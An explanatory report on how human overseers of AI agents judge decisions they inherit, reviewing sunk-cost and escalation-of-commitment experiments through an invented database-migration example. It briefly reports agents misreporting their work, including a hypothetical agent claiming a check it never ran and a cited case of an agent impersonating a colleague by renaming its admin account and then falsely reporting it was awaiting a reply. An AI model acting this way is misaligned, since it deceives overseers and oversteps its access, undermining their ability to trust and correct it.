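# How people judge an AI agent's decisions when they inherit its earlier choices

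## What a path effect is, and when the past should count

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, choosing its own actions and using tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a database. Most agents consist of a large language model (LLM), which picks the next action, and a harness, the ordinary software that runs the action and returns the result to the model. Organisations give agents work that lasts for hours, but a person still has to approve the risky steps, correct mistakes or finish the job when the agent gets stuck. Often the agent has already made dozens of choices by the time that person has to decide something. A colleague may have made other choices, and the person deciding may have made none of them.

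People might judge the same next step differently depending on whether they made the earlier choices themselves, inherited them from someone else, or are only observing. Psychologists and economists have studied versions of this question since at least the 1980s, mostly with investments, tickets and gambles. The concern is newer in AI research. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue that human judgements enter at every stage of training and supervising AI systems, and that researchers have done little to examine the psychology of those judgements. The first of the five bottlenecks they list in human supervision is "biased and context-sensitive judgement".

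### A migration, half done

We use one invented example throughout. A company is moving its customer records from an old database to a new one, which engineers call a migration. On Monday an engineer, Dana, gives the job to a coding agent and tells it to write its own conversion script instead of using the database vendor's standard tool. The agent inspects the old tables, decides how to handle duplicate customers, picks a date format, writes the script, tests it on a copy and converts six of the ten tables. The seventh holds live payment records, so the agent stops and asks for approval. Dana has gone home by then, so the request goes to her colleague Omar.

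An agent's trajectory is the ordered record of what it saw, did and produced. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) writes a trajectory as an alternating sequence x₀, a₀, o₁, x₁, and so on, where x is the state of the agent and its surroundings, a is an action and o is the result the agent observes. Omar's screen shows the last state in that sequence: six converted tables, four old ones and a script. Everything before it is in a log that he may or may not read.

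Omar is the overseer, the person who may approve, correct, stop or take over the agent's work. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), an overseer has to permit actions as they come up, check whether the agent chose correctly, judge whether its steps are safe and foresee what might follow, all while trying to get their own work done. The paper adds that people tend to rely on quick, intuitive thinking when decisions are routine, and cites early evidence that they mostly deal with coding agents this way. So Omar probably won't use the log to work out what happened on Monday before he answers.

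### Author, inheritor, observer

Dana decided to write a custom script, so she is the author of that decision. Omar is an inheritor because he must decide what to do next, given a choice that someone else made. If an auditor reads the log next month and reports on whether the approval was sensible, she is an observer, because she evaluates the approval but makes no decisions about the migration.

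One person can hold several of these positions at once, because each is a relation to one particular choice. Dana chose the script, but the agent chose the date format and the treatment of duplicates. If she had stayed late to answer the request herself, she would have been the author of one earlier decision and the inheritor of the rest. Omar becomes an author when he approves table seven, and by table eight he is judging the continuation of something he started. The auditor becomes an inheritor if her manager asks her to repair what she finds.

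With agents the mixture is normal, partly because people do not know which choices exist. *Atlas* (2026) describes researchers who used agents for long research tasks and found that the agents had settled consequential questions without pointing them out. One participant described "forks in the road" where the agent could have gone five ways and simply took one. A person in that situation may feel like the author of the whole project after choosing only its goal.

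### Same situation, different judgement

Now suppose Dana did stay, and she and Omar separately consider the same request. They see the same tables and script, and they have the same options and the same evidence about what each option would lead to. Dana approves and Omar refuses. If they differ because Dana made Monday's decision and Omar did not, this is a path effect. A path effect is a difference in how a decision is judged that comes from how the situation was reached, when the situation, the options and the evidence are the same. The history can vary in what happened or in who did it.

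A little notation helps. Let s stand for the present situation, including the options and the evidence about them. Let h stand for the history, including who made which choice. Write J(s, h) for the judgement a person reaches. There is a path effect whenever

J(s, h) ≠ J(s, h′)

for two histories h and h′ that lead to the same s.

A path effect violates what decision theorists call separability, the principle that a choice should depend only on what can still happen, and not on the route to the present. In the notation above, J(s, h) = J(s, h′) for every pair of histories that arrive at s. Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer (2010), in *Are Bygones Bygones?*, state the principle with decision trees. If the part of a tree that starts at any choice point is presented as a separate problem, a person should make the same choice there as in the full tree. Much of economics relies on separability because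 the usual way to solve a problem with several stages is to work out the last choice first and then move backward to the beginning. This method only works if the last choice does not depend on how the person reached it.

The definition depends on people having "the same evidence", which is rare in real workplaces. Dana remembers why she distrusted the vendor's tool, whereas Omar has a log. If a company found that authors approve more often than inheritors, the gap might come entirely from what the authors know. People with different pasts also tend to face different choices. Cubitt and colleagues make this point about the television show *Deal or No Deal*, where contestants seem to take more or less risk after good or bad luck. Lucky and unlucky contestants have different prizes left and get different offers, so no two people face the same choice after different pasts. Approval logs from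 AI agents have the same problem, so testing for a path effect requires experiments.

### A direct test of separability

Cubitt and colleagues set up such a case at the University of Nottingham, with 377 participants, mostly students. Everyone who got to choose had the same options: £8 for certain, or an 80% chance of £14 and otherwise nothing. The groups differed in what happened before the choice. The first group had nothing to do beforehand. The second had to pick one of eight grey squares, knowing that six of them would end the task with no money. The third had to pick six different squares in turn, knowing that one of the eight was a losing square. Both procedures give a 25% chance of getting through, but those who got through had avoided losing six times in the third group and only once in the second.

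Two bodies of theory predicted that this would matter, but in opposite directions. Many people prefer a sure £8 to a good chance of £14, but prefer the bigger prize when both chances are small. Someone with these preferences who reaches the choice and looks back over the whole game is in effect choosing between a 20% chance of £14 and a 25% chance of £8, and so might gamble. Research on mood suggested that they would take the sure £8, because people who have just been lucky feel good and want to avoid further risk.

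Neither happened to any measurable degree. Of the 48 people with no history, 27 (56%) chose the risky option, as did 24 (48%) of the 50 who had survived one draw and 24 (52%) of the 46 who had survived six. These differences were far from significant (test statistic 0.67). When the experimenters asked for reasons, only 4 of the 144 people mentioned the past. The sample did include the kind of people the first theory describes. In a follow-up questionnaire with hypothetical gambles, 54% preferred a risky prize to a certain one, and 88% preferred it after the experimenters cut both chances to a fifth of their original size.

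The result deserves some weight, but the groups were small. A rough calculation from the published counts puts the difference between people without a history and people with one at 6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −11 to +23, so a moderate effect is still possible. For this report, the kind of history matters more than the size of the groups. Luck brought these people to their choice, and nobody had decided anything, spent anything on a plan or put their name to one. The experiment therefore suggests that past events alone have little effect on choices, but it doesn't show what happens when the past includes someone's decision. Studies of escalation of commitment, in which people put more into a course of action after evidence that it is failing, do include an earlier decision.

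### The same hours as a cost and as a clue

Sunk costs are the part of the past that textbooks most often tell people to ignore. A sunk cost is money, time or effort already spent that no present option can recover. As Steele (1996) sets out the reasoning, the cost of an action is what one gives up by taking it, so the only costs worth weighing are future ones that can still be avoided. Arkes and Blumer state the same doctrine as "sunk costs are irrelevant to current decisions".

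Suppose the migration script needs 2 more hours to finish if Omar approves it. There is a 10% chance that it corrupts the payment records, which would take 40 hours to repair. The expected time for approving is therefore 2 + 0.10 × 40 = 6 hours. The vendor's tool could do the remaining work in 4 hours with negligible risk, so Omar should switch.

Dana and the agent have already put 30 hours into the script. Counting those hours, the expected total is 36 hours if they continue and 34 if they switch. Had they put in only 3 hours, the totals would be 9 and 7. Switching saves 2 hours in both cases because the hours already spent count equally toward both options. An overseer who would switch after 3 hours but approves continuing after 30, because so much work would go to waste, is basing the decision on the hours already spent, which adds 2 expected hours of work.

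The second calculation changes only the time needed to switch to the vendor's tool, which is now 8 hours. Approving still takes an expected 6 hours, so an overseer who knows nothing about the past should approve. But on Monday the agent reported that the row counts in the test copy matched the original, and Omar finds in the log that it never ran the comparison. Suppose that in the company's earlier projects, false reports of this kind occurred in 60% of runs with a corrupting script and in 10% of runs with a sound one. Out of 100 runs, 10 have a corrupting script and 6 of those contain a false report; 90 have a sound script and 9 of those contain one. So 6 of the 15 runs with a false report end in corruption, and Omar's estimate of the chance of corruption should rise from 10% to 40%. Approving now takes an expected 2 + 0.40 × 40 = 18 hours.

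| What Omar knows about the past | Approve (expected hours ahead) | Switch (hours ahead) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours spent, no bad signs | 6 | 4 | Switch |
| 30 hours spent, no bad signs | 6 | 4 | Switch |
| 30 hours spent, no bad signs, dearer tool | 6 | 8 | Approve |
| 30 hours spent, false report, dearer tool | 18 | 8 | Switch |

The past can change Omar's mind in both calculations, but the change is a mistake only in the first. In the second, the false report is evidence about what the script will do tomorrow, and Omar would lose 10 expected hours if he ignored it because it is in the past. Using it is consistent with separability, because the evidence is part of s. Similarly, two overseers show a path effect if both have read the log and still disagree depending on who gave Monday's instruction, but not if they disagree because only one of them has read it.

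The first mistake, sunk cost bias, is well known, but it is less clear how often people make it. Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020), in *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, found no standard sunk cost bias in a two-stage investment task, and Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Ichiba and Stalinski, in *To the Depths of the Sunk Cost*, call the effect "empirically elusive".

### Other good reasons to look back

A false report is evidence about the agent's competence, or possibly its aims. An agent's history can also include a fact about the world that isn't visible in the present state. Wang and colleagues describe a run in which an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for a file location. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and reported for 81 turns that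 it was waiting for a reply. Anyone who looked at the user list afterwards would have seen an ordinary entry for Alex Turner, but the renaming is in the log.

The same study examined 95 failed runs. The median error occurred 18% of the way through, and in 72% of the runs the trajectory contained evidence that contradicted the error before the failure. In most of those cases, no agent acted on it. An LLM annotated the runs, so some caution is warranted. A larger limitation for an overseer is that the sample contains only failures. Omar's 40% depended on knowing how often false reports turn up in runs that go well, which can't be learned from failed runs alone.

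Evidence from the past also becomes less useful as the present becomes easier to inspect. If Omar can compare the row counts himself in ten minutes, Monday's false report no longer matters for judging them, though it still bears on the agent's other claims that he hasn't checked.

Earlier steps also change what the present options are worth, even for someone with no attachment to those steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) uses John Broome's version of the story of Abraham, who sets out to sacrifice his son and considers turning back at the foot of the mountain. Turning back there is worse than never having set out, because the journey has already damaged the trust between father and son. Similarly, with the database half converted, returning to the vendor's tool on Wednesday may mean undoing six tables, and Omar should count the hours that would take, since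 they lie ahead of him. *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (McAfee, Mialon and Mialon, 2010) adds limits of money and time to the reasons why it can be rational to respond to past spending. If the company booked a 40-hour maintenance window and has used 30 hours, a 12-hour alternative no longer fits.

Promises work in a similar way. Perhaps Dana told the finance team that payment records would keep the field names in her script, and finance rebuilt its reports around them. On Wednesday, she still has a duty to keep that promise, and breaking it would still do harm. Both considerations also apply to Omar to some extent if he acts for the same company.

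Baliga and Ely argue in *Mnemonomics* that the size of a past investment can itself be informative. If an investor has forgotten some of the reasons for starting a project, a large sum already spent suggests that the project once looked good enough to justify it. This gives the investor a reason to continue that someone with a perfect memory would not need. In their experiment, participants playing a simple version of this problem leaned against continuing when sunk costs were high, but this tendency reversed when the experimenters restricted their memory.

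The same problem is worse for an inheritor, since Omar never knew Dana's reasons. The 30 hours are evidence that the project is worth continuing only if they were spent because someone judged it worthwhile, and an agent's hours often are not. Wang and colleagues observe that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty, so the length of a run often reflects error. Thirty hours of a careful engineer's time would be stronger evidence than thirty hours of an agent retrying a broken command, and Omar needs the log to know which he has.

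### Can it be reasonable to honour a sunk cost?

All of these reasons are consistent with separability, because each depends on something still to come. Some philosophers go further. In *The Sunk Cost “Fallacy” Is Not a Fallacy*, Doody says that you honour sunk costs if you choose one option over another but would have been disposed to choose the other had the costs not been sunk, holding all else fixed. For example, you might go to the opera because you bought a $100 ticket, even though you would rather stay at home and would have done so had you found the ticket in the street.

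In Doody's next version of the case, a clerk giving you change for a large banknote mistakenly hands you an opera ticket instead of a $100 bill, and you notice too late. You have lost the same $100 to the same opera, but Doody reports feeling no pressure to go. The pressure seems to come from having bought the ticket on purpose. Staying at home would show that you misjudged the purchase, while going lets you tell a story in which it made sense. Doody argues that social creatures can reasonably care about such stories, because people choose teammates partly by their stories.

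Doody does not apply the argument to overseers, but Omar is more like the person with the clerk's ticket than the person who bought one. If the diagnosis is right, the 30 hours should influence Dana much more than him.

Whether giving in would be rational depends on what "holding all else fixed" covers. Doody illustrates the difficulty with guilt. If abandoning a purchase reliably makes you feel bad, that feeling is a future consequence, and perhaps you should weigh it. Similarly, if s includes Dana's reputation, she no longer violates separability when she protects it. But one can describe any sensitivity to the past as a preference about the future, so if all such preferences are included, nobody ever violates the principle. A practical solution for oversight is to ask whose consequences count. The company wants its payment records intact, so an approval that saves Dana some embarrassment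 but loses 2 hours in expectation may be sensible for her, but it is still an error by the standard of the job she is overseeing.

### Changes in trust, and the order of cases

Two other phenomena can be mistaken for path effects. One is ordinary updating of trust, in which experience with an agent changes what a person expects from it. A participant in *Atlas* who had been "bit hard" by decisions he could not see became less willing to hand the agent long tasks in later sessions. Those tasks were new and he had new evidence about the agent, so his caution may have been correct. People can also update their trust without using an agent less. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026), a theoretical paper, suggests that after a serious error a person may rely on an AI system as much as before but check its answers against sources instead of accepting them.

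Swapping the agent can separate the two. If a different agent with a spotless record runs the rest of Dana's script, distrust of the first agent's conduct should fade, although doubts about the script it wrote may remain. If Dana still favours the custom script more than Omar does when both have the same evidence, her trust in the first agent cannot explain it. Updating can also go wrong. If Omar read one false report and put the risk of corruption at 90%, he would be overreacting to evidence, which is a different fault from honouring a sunk cost and needs a different remedy.

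The order of unrelated cases can also shift judgement. In *Residual Information of Previous Decision Affects Evidence Accumulation in Current Decision*, Olianezhad, Tohidi-Moghaddam and colleagues had six people watch clouds of moving dots and report, thousands of times, whether the dots drifted left or right. The direction varied at random from trial to trial, so the last answer held no information about the next. Yet people were more often right when the correct answer matched the one they had just given. Their odds of being right were about 28% higher in the fitted model, and the pattern held whether or not the previous answer had been correct.

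Results from six people judging dots for a fraction of a second are a weak basis for predictions about engineers, but the distinction is still useful because an overseer with a queue of requests is open to both influences. If Omar approves table seven more readily because he has just approved nine harmless requests from other projects, the cause is his own recent approvals, not how the migration reached its present state. Experimenters studying path effects have to shuffle the order of cases, or they will mistake one influence for the other.

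## Does having made the earlier choice change the next judgement?

In the Nottingham experiment, people reached their choice through luck, which made no measurable difference to what they chose. The classic experiment that includes an earlier decision is much older, and Staw reported it in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976). He suspected that people sometimes put more into an investment that is going badly, especially if it was their own idea, although the common expectation was that they would change course.

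### An investment in two rounds

The participants were 240 business students, each playing a financial officer at an invented company with a Consumer division and an Industrial division. The exercise ran as follows:

1. The company had $10 million to give to one of the divisions. Some students chose the division themselves, while others learned that another financial officer had already chosen it.
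2. Every student then saw the financial results that followed. In the good version, the chosen division had returned to profit while the other kept declining. In the bad version, the chosen division had sunk further while the other improved.
3. The student divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

Commitment was measured as the share of the $20 million that students gave to the division that had received the first investment. The students who had chosen that division themselves were authors, and the rest were inheritors. Both groups saw the same kind of results, so a difference in commitment between them could be a path effect.

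*A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues, 2025) summarises the original findings. It reports differences as d, the gap between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. People who had made the earlier choice committed more than people who had inherited it (d = 0.49), and people with bad results committed more than people with good ones (d = 0.55). People who had made the choice and got bad results committed the most, and the gap between choosers and inheritors depended on how the investment had turned out, which statisticians call an interaction. This interaction made the experiment famous because it suggested that people put more money into a failing plan to defend having chosen it. It was also the weakest of the three effects, with a test statistic of 5.56, compared with 14.40 for who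 made the choice and 17.93 for how the investment turned out.

### What happened when other researchers repeated it

Dhanda and colleagues repeated the exercise online with 400 American adults, using the same case and nearly the same materials. They preregistered the study by filing their plan before collecting the data. The table shows, in millions of dollars, how much of the $20 million people allocated on average to the division chosen earlier.

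| Results of the first investment | Authors | Inheritors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 11.49 | 9.02 | 2.47 |
| Bad | 8.41 | 6.99 | 1.42 |

Authors again committed more than inheritors. The difference was modest but fairly secure in this sample (d = 0.41, 95% interval 0.21 to 0.60). If the answers follow a bell curve, a randomly picked author would commit more than a randomly picked inheritor about 61% of the time.

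The results did not support the rest of Staw's original claim. People committed more after good results than after bad ones (d = 0.53), the reverse of what Staw found. There was also no significant interaction between the earlier result and who had made the earlier choice (p = 0.27). If anything, the gap between people who had made that choice and people who had inherited it was wider after good results.

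An even split would have given each division $10 million. People who had made the earlier choice themselves and then saw bad results gave the failing division $8.41 million, so they were moving money away from it, though less than people who had inherited the choice. "Escalation" is a misleading word for this, because people were favoring the division they had chosen, whether it had since done well or badly.

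The bottom row of the table matters most for overseers, because requests for approval are hardest to judge when something has gone wrong. The evidence for that row is weaker than the overall result suggests. By a rough calculation from the published averages and test statistics, the difference of 1.42 million is about two standard errors from zero, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.1 to 2.8 million.

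The exercise also has no right answer, and adding participants would not fix that. A struggling division might be a bad investment or might be the one that most needs the money, and the case does not include enough information to tell which. The exercise can therefore show that people who made the earlier choice differ from people who inherited it, but not which group is making the mistake.

### A card game with the cards face up

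Doerflinger, Martiny-Huenger and Gollwitzer (2023), in *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions*, used a task that does have a right answer, a version of Texas hold'em poker played against a computer. Each side holds two cards, both can use five shared cards, and the best five-card hand wins. The player pays points to reveal the shared cards one at a time and can quit before any payment. There is no bluffing, and points convert into money.

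Fifty-one people played 100 rounds each in Experiment 1. They played half of the rounds from the beginning, and in the other half they took over after the computer had revealed between one and four cards at random and spent the corresponding points. People were more likely to keep spending points in rounds where they had spent the earlier points themselves.

Doerflinger and colleagues report the size of this effect as an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so an odds ratio of 2 raises a 50% chance to 67%. The published ratio for authorship is 10.18, but it applies to a hand with no chance of losing and no earlier payments, so there was nothing to inherit. The other coefficients imply a ratio of around 3.2 for a hand with a 50% chance of losing after one earlier payment, and around 2.2 after four.

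Experiment 1 also had two weaknesses. Players knew the computer's payments were random and may have distrusted them for that reason. The value of an early payment depended on what the player would do later in the round, so the researchers could not say which early decisions were mistakes.

### The break-even point

Experiment 2, in which 49 people each played 150 rounds, fixed both problems. Three shared cards were face up from the start, and the player could also see the opponent's cards. Investing 50 points revealed the fourth shared card, and investing another 100 points revealed the fifth and settled the round.

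The player made the first investment in a third of the rounds. In another third, a program named "Random" decided by the equivalent of a coin toss. In the remaining third, a program named "Maximize" invested only when the chance of losing was lower than the chance of winning or tying. The researchers explained both programs to the players, and the screen showed which one was deciding. Rounds in which a program declined to invest did not count. The player always made the second decision, and the analysis covers only that decision.

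Suppose the first investment has been made, whoever made it. The round began with 150 points, of which 100 are left. Quitting keeps those 100. Reinvesting pays 300 points for a win and nothing for a loss. If p is the chance of losing, and we ignore ties, which are rare, reinvesting is worth 300 × (1 − p) points on average. So it is the better choice when

300 × (1 − p) > 100, which means p < 2/3.

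This calculation doesn't depend on who made the first investment. Eight cards are face up at the second decision: two for each side and four shared. That leaves 44 cards in a standard 52-card deck that could come next, and p is the fraction of them that would make the opponent win. Reinvesting pays if at most 29 of the 44 are losing cards. Someone who made the first investment knows no more about those 44 cards than someone who inherited it. Dana, by contrast, knows things about the migration that Omar doesn't.

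The screen did not show the odds, so players had to estimate them by eye. A player who is bad at this might sensibly treat the first investment as a clue about the hand. If players were doing this, "Maximize" should have been the most persuasive investor, because it calculated the odds correctly every time.

### People trusted their own choices most

Compared with rounds that "Random" had started, the odds of reinvesting were 1.67 times as high when "Maximize" had made the first investment and 5.87 times as high when the player had. In a direct comparison, players also reinvested more after their own choice than after one made by "Maximize".

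These odds ratios again apply to a hand that cannot lose, so the percentages below cover more ordinary hands. They are rough calculations from the published coefficients, for hands that the player had said beforehand they would invest in.

| Who made the first investment | Reinvested with a 30% chance of losing | Reinvested with an 80% chance of losing |
|---|---|---|
| "Random" | 82% | 44% |
| "Maximize" | 86% | 49% |
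| The player | 94% | 65% |
| *Best choice* | *Always reinvest* | *Always quit* |

Every group sometimes quit good hands and often reinvested in bad ones. Authors more often persisted too long with bad hands, while inheritors more often gave up on good ones. Research on escalation has mostly looked at persisting too long, but quitting too early can lose more points. With a 30% chance of losing, reinvesting is worth 210 points, which is 110 more than quitting. With an 80% chance, it is worth 60 points, which is 40 less than quitting. Compared with the "Maximize" rounds, the authors' extra persistence gains them about 9 points on the good hand and loses them about 6 on the bad one.

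Doerflinger and colleagues conclude that authorship made decisions worse, partly because the second decision had a lower expected value in the player's own rounds than in the rounds that "Maximize" started. That comparison is not quite fair, because "Maximize" only let promising hands through, and a promising hand raises the expected value of reinvesting no matter who decides. A safer reading, based on hands with the same odds, is that authorship makes decisions worse when the project is bad and better when it is good.

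Experiment 3, a preregistered study, repeated the game online with 80 people and 90 rounds each. The odds ratios were smaller, at 1.45 for "Maximize" and 2.69 for the player's own choice, but the order was the same. This time half of the players saw their points grow from zero, while the other half saw them shrink from 27,000. Prospect theory, an account of decisions under risk, predicts that people gamble more when they think in terms of losses. The players who saw losses did reinvest more (odds ratio 1.72), mostly on inherited hands. This narrowed the gap between authors and inheritors, although the statistical support for the narrowing was marginal (p = 0.047).

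Two features of the game limit what we can conclude from it. The money was real but tiny. In Experiment 3, 5,000 points were worth one pound, so reinvesting on the bad hand in the table cost less than a penny on average. Every inheritor also took over from a computer program, so distrust of software could explain part of the gap. It can't be the whole explanation, because in the investment exercise the predecessor was a human colleague, and people who had made the earlier choice themselves still committed more.

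### Explanation one: defending the earlier choice

The usual explanation is self-justification. According to *The Reciprocal Relationships Between Escalation, Anger, and Confidence in Investment Decisions* (Jackson, Howes and colleagues, 2018), someone who starts a project believes it will succeed. Giving up contradicts that belief and causes cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting thoughts. Continuing in the hope of a recovery lets the person keep believing the choice was sound, and also protects their reputation.

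If this is right, the gap between authors and inheritors should be widest after failure, because people have little to justify when things go well. The original experiment showed this pattern, but the replication did not. In Experiment 2 of the card game, the effect of authorship on the odds of reinvesting also did not depend reliably on how bad the hand was. Experiment 1 did show a wider gap on bad hands, but that may be because almost everyone continued with good hands, so authors could not continue much more often than inheritors.

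Dhanda and colleagues nonetheless read their result as support for self-justification. The result seems to fit better with a general attachment to one's own choices, of which self-justification after failure is at most one part. *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996), an older experiment with 257 undergraduates, also supports this reading. It found that responsibility and bad results both contributed to escalation, but that escalation could occur without them.

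Studies of repeated failure don't settle the question. Jackson and colleagues had 110 students play a vice president whose radar project kept running late and needing more money. About 98% continued at the first opportunity to abandon it, but only 68% did at the fourth. Their confidence fell and their anger rose. A growing need to justify the project could have made students more persistent after each failure, but Jackson and colleagues predicted the decline because excuses become harder to find. Since a theory based on justification can explain either pattern, this result gives it little support. The study also can't show whether people who inherited the project would have quit sooner, because every student had made the earlier choice themselves.

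### Explanation two: authors liked the option all along

People usually choose what they already prefer. In the investment exercise, an author who picked the Consumer division probably thought it was the better one, whereas an inheritor was assigned the first investment and may well have preferred Industrial. The two groups would then differ at the second decision even if making the first choice had no effect on anyone.

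According to Doerflinger and colleagues, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2009) measured people's preferences for the initial options and found that these preferences fully accounted for the effect of responsibility. This was true both in a hypothetical investment and in a task where people could keep or drop a strategy.

People's existing opinions are a serious rival explanation for path effects. Suppose Dana approves the migration of table seven because she has always thought custom scripts safer than vendor tools. Omar would approve it too if he shared that opinion. Their judgements then differ because of an opinion Dana held before Monday, and having made Monday's decision adds nothing to the difference. A fair test would compare her with an inheritor who would have made the same choice.

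The card game attempts such a test. Before playing, participants saw the opening of all 150 hands and said whether they would invest in each. They were more likely to reinvest later in hands they had said yes to (odds ratio 3.46 in Experiment 2 and 2.10 in Experiment 3), so preferences matter. But among hands with the same answer, whether participants had made the earlier choice themselves still had an effect.

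This weakens the preference explanation but doesn't quite eliminate it, because the players' own rounds and the inherited rounds were selected differently. In their own rounds, players reached the second decision only if they had just chosen to invest, so every hand they judged was one they had liked moments earlier. Inherited hands had to pass a program's test, and the only record of whether the player liked them was one yes-or-no answer from before the game. People are not perfectly consistent over 150 quick answers, so some hands that got a "yes" before the game would have got a "no" during it. Those hands remain among the inherited rounds but are missing from the players' own, so some of the remaining gap may still be preference. Asking players whether they would invest, just before revealing who gets to decide, would help separate preference from the effect of having made the earlier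 choice.

People who made the earlier choice might also look for different evidence, or weigh it differently. Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt (2012) wrote in *Biased Information Processing in the Escalation Paradigm* that little was still known about this 36 years after the original experiment. Players in the card game can't search selectively, because the cards are visible, but they could still judge an inherited hand more dispassionately than their own.

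### Explanation three: fear of regret

People may also continue a project because they imagine the regret they would feel if they gave up and it then succeeded. The key study, by Wong and Kwong in 2007, reported large effects for responsibility (d = 0.81) and the possibility of regret (d = 0.63). Dhanda and colleagues repeated it with 568 American adults.

Participants imagined waiting for a bus with two friends and having a $10 bet on whether it would come soon. Either the participant was responsible for the bet, or a friend had made it and passed it on to them. The researchers also varied whether someone who withdrew from the bet would learn if the bus had come in time, because people have less to regret if they never find out. Participants rated how willing they were to continue the bet from 0 to 100.

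Neither responsibility for the earlier choice nor the possibility of regret had a detectable effect on willingness to continue (p = 0.39 and 0.55, respectively), and there was no interaction between them. Among people who would find out about the bus, those who had made the earlier choice expected more regret than those who had inherited it, both if they withdrew and the bus came (5.50 against 4.70 on a ten-point scale) and if they continued and lost (7.32 against 6.10). Expecting more regret either way may explain why having made the choice did not clearly increase willingness to continue.

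The replication merged two of the original studies into one design, changed some of the wording and used American adults instead of Hong Kong students. Effects as large as the original ones should still have appeared despite these changes. The same paper also tested whether fear of regret affects risk-taking, by having 441 people choose between a risky and a safe gamble under different rules about which outcomes they would learn. Around 79% took the safe gamble, with no reliable difference between the rules.

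The failure is also evidence against a general effect of having made the earlier choice. In the bus bet, as in the investment exercise, some people made a choice and others took it over. The bus bet had more participants, and it showed no difference between the two groups in what they were willing to do.

### Null results, with and without real money

Other evidence counts against the 2025 replication. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, repeated the investment exercise with 365 Polish-speaking participants and found no escalation. Participants put more money into the more promising projects. Dhanda and colleagues suggest that translating the materials may have made the difference, but that is a weak explanation if the effect is supposed to be general. FORRT's replication record, *Knee-deep in the big muddy*,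 also lists a 2022 attempt by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt with mixed results.

Singer and Singer (1986), in *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, found no escalation a decade after the original study. They tested only participants who had made the first choice themselves and then saw bad results. These participants either cut the funds of the division they had chosen or split the money about evenly, which fits the 8.41 million in the recent replication. Because the study had no inheritors for comparison, it can't show whether the participants still favoured their own choice more than someone else would have.

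All of these are role-plays in which nobody gains or loses anything. Doerflinger and colleagues count very few tests of responsibility with real consequences. In one, from 1998, Kirby and Davis had participants run a small "company" that solved word puzzles with a failing strategy. Those who had picked the strategy themselves invested more in continuing it. But the profits only bought raffle tickets, everyone ended up with the same number, and the feedback about the strategy was false.

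The strongest evidence against an effect comes from Negrini and colleagues, who ran an investment task with real money and varied both the size of the first investment and who was responsible for it. Responsibility made no difference to whether people continued. People who had already spent more were less likely to continue, which is the opposite of the sunk cost bias. The usual bias did appear when the researchers used hypothetical scenarios. If people make opposite choices in real and imagined investments, decades of role-play studies are an unreliable guide to real decisions.

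The past can still influence decisions when the stakes are real. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2021) had participants work to earn a lottery, then offered to exchange it for a strictly better one. Twenty-three percent refused. The tendency to overvalue things one already owns explained only about a third of the refusals. But the experiment tested the effect of effort already spent, not of having made an earlier choice.

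The card game and the investment task of Negrini and colleagues gave different results on responsibility, even though both paid participants for their decisions. Doerflinger and colleagues propose that the results differ because of what people knew when they first invested. Negrini's participants knew neither the cost of the first investment nor its chance of success, so they could hardly regard it as a good decision of their own, whereas card players saw the hand before backing it. This explanation was made after the fact, and nobody appears to have tested it by varying that knowledge within one experiment. But it is plausible, and if it is right, people who give an agent a goal without knowing which choices will follow might feel little attachment to any of those choices.

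### The meta-analysis

Sleesman and colleagues published a meta-analysis of research on escalation in 2012, which covered more than 160 studies according to Jackson and colleagues. It found support for responsibility for the initial decision as a cause of escalation, along with money and time already spent, confidence and anticipated regret. Threats to a person's self-image were among the strongest predictors. Preference for the initial option had a small positive effect, but Sleesman and colleagues considered it too weak to explain the effect of responsibility.

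Pooling this many studies makes it unlikely that the responsibility effect is a fluke of one laboratory. But most of the experiments were role-plays, so the pooled result shares their main weakness. The support for anticipated regret also predates the failed replication of its key study. The preregistered d of 0.41 is probably a better guide to the size of the effect in role-plays, though the two failed replications are a reason to expect a somewhat smaller one. There are too few studies of decisions with real money to estimate the effect there, and their results conflict.

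Sleesman and colleagues also compared studies in which participants made the first decision with studies that only told them they had, and found about the same escalation in both. They took this as evidence against the preference explanation, because people who are only told that they chose something needn't have preferred it. Doerflinger and colleagues reply that the result is also a problem for the responsibility explanation, since a real choice should bind people more than an imaginary one. Perhaps escalation depends on whether people regard the decision as theirs, and an assigned role can lead them to do so without any choice. If so, Omar could start to act like an author as soon as his manager tells him that the migration is now his project.

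## What people do with choices they inherit

Researchers have so far used inheritors as a comparison group to measure how strongly people favour their own earlier choices, but inheritors can have biases of their own. In the card game, they often quit hands that were worth playing. In the 2025 repetition of the investment exercise, they gave the earlier division less than half of the money even when it had done well.

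Omar also inherits two things from Monday: the 30 hours that Dana and the agent spent, and the decision to write a custom script. One could influence him even if the other doesn't.

### A cake that someone else paid for

In *The Interpersonal Sunk-Cost Effect*, Olivola (2018) tested whether people honour sunk costs only to defend their own decisions, in which case they would ignore what other people had spent. Across eight experiments, 6,076 participants read short scenarios and said what they would do. Olivola varied how much had already been spent and whether the participant or another person had spent it.

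The Association for Psychological Science's *How Other People’s Investments Can Elicit the Sunk-Cost Fallacy* describes a scenario in which you take a slice of chocolate cheesecake at a potluck, find it so rich that you are full after a couple of bites, and have to decide whether to finish it. In one version, the buyer found the $50 cake on sale for $15 at a local bakery. In the other, the buyer could only get it for $60 at a bakery 45 minutes away. People were more likely to finish the slice if the cake had cost more, even when a friend had bought it.

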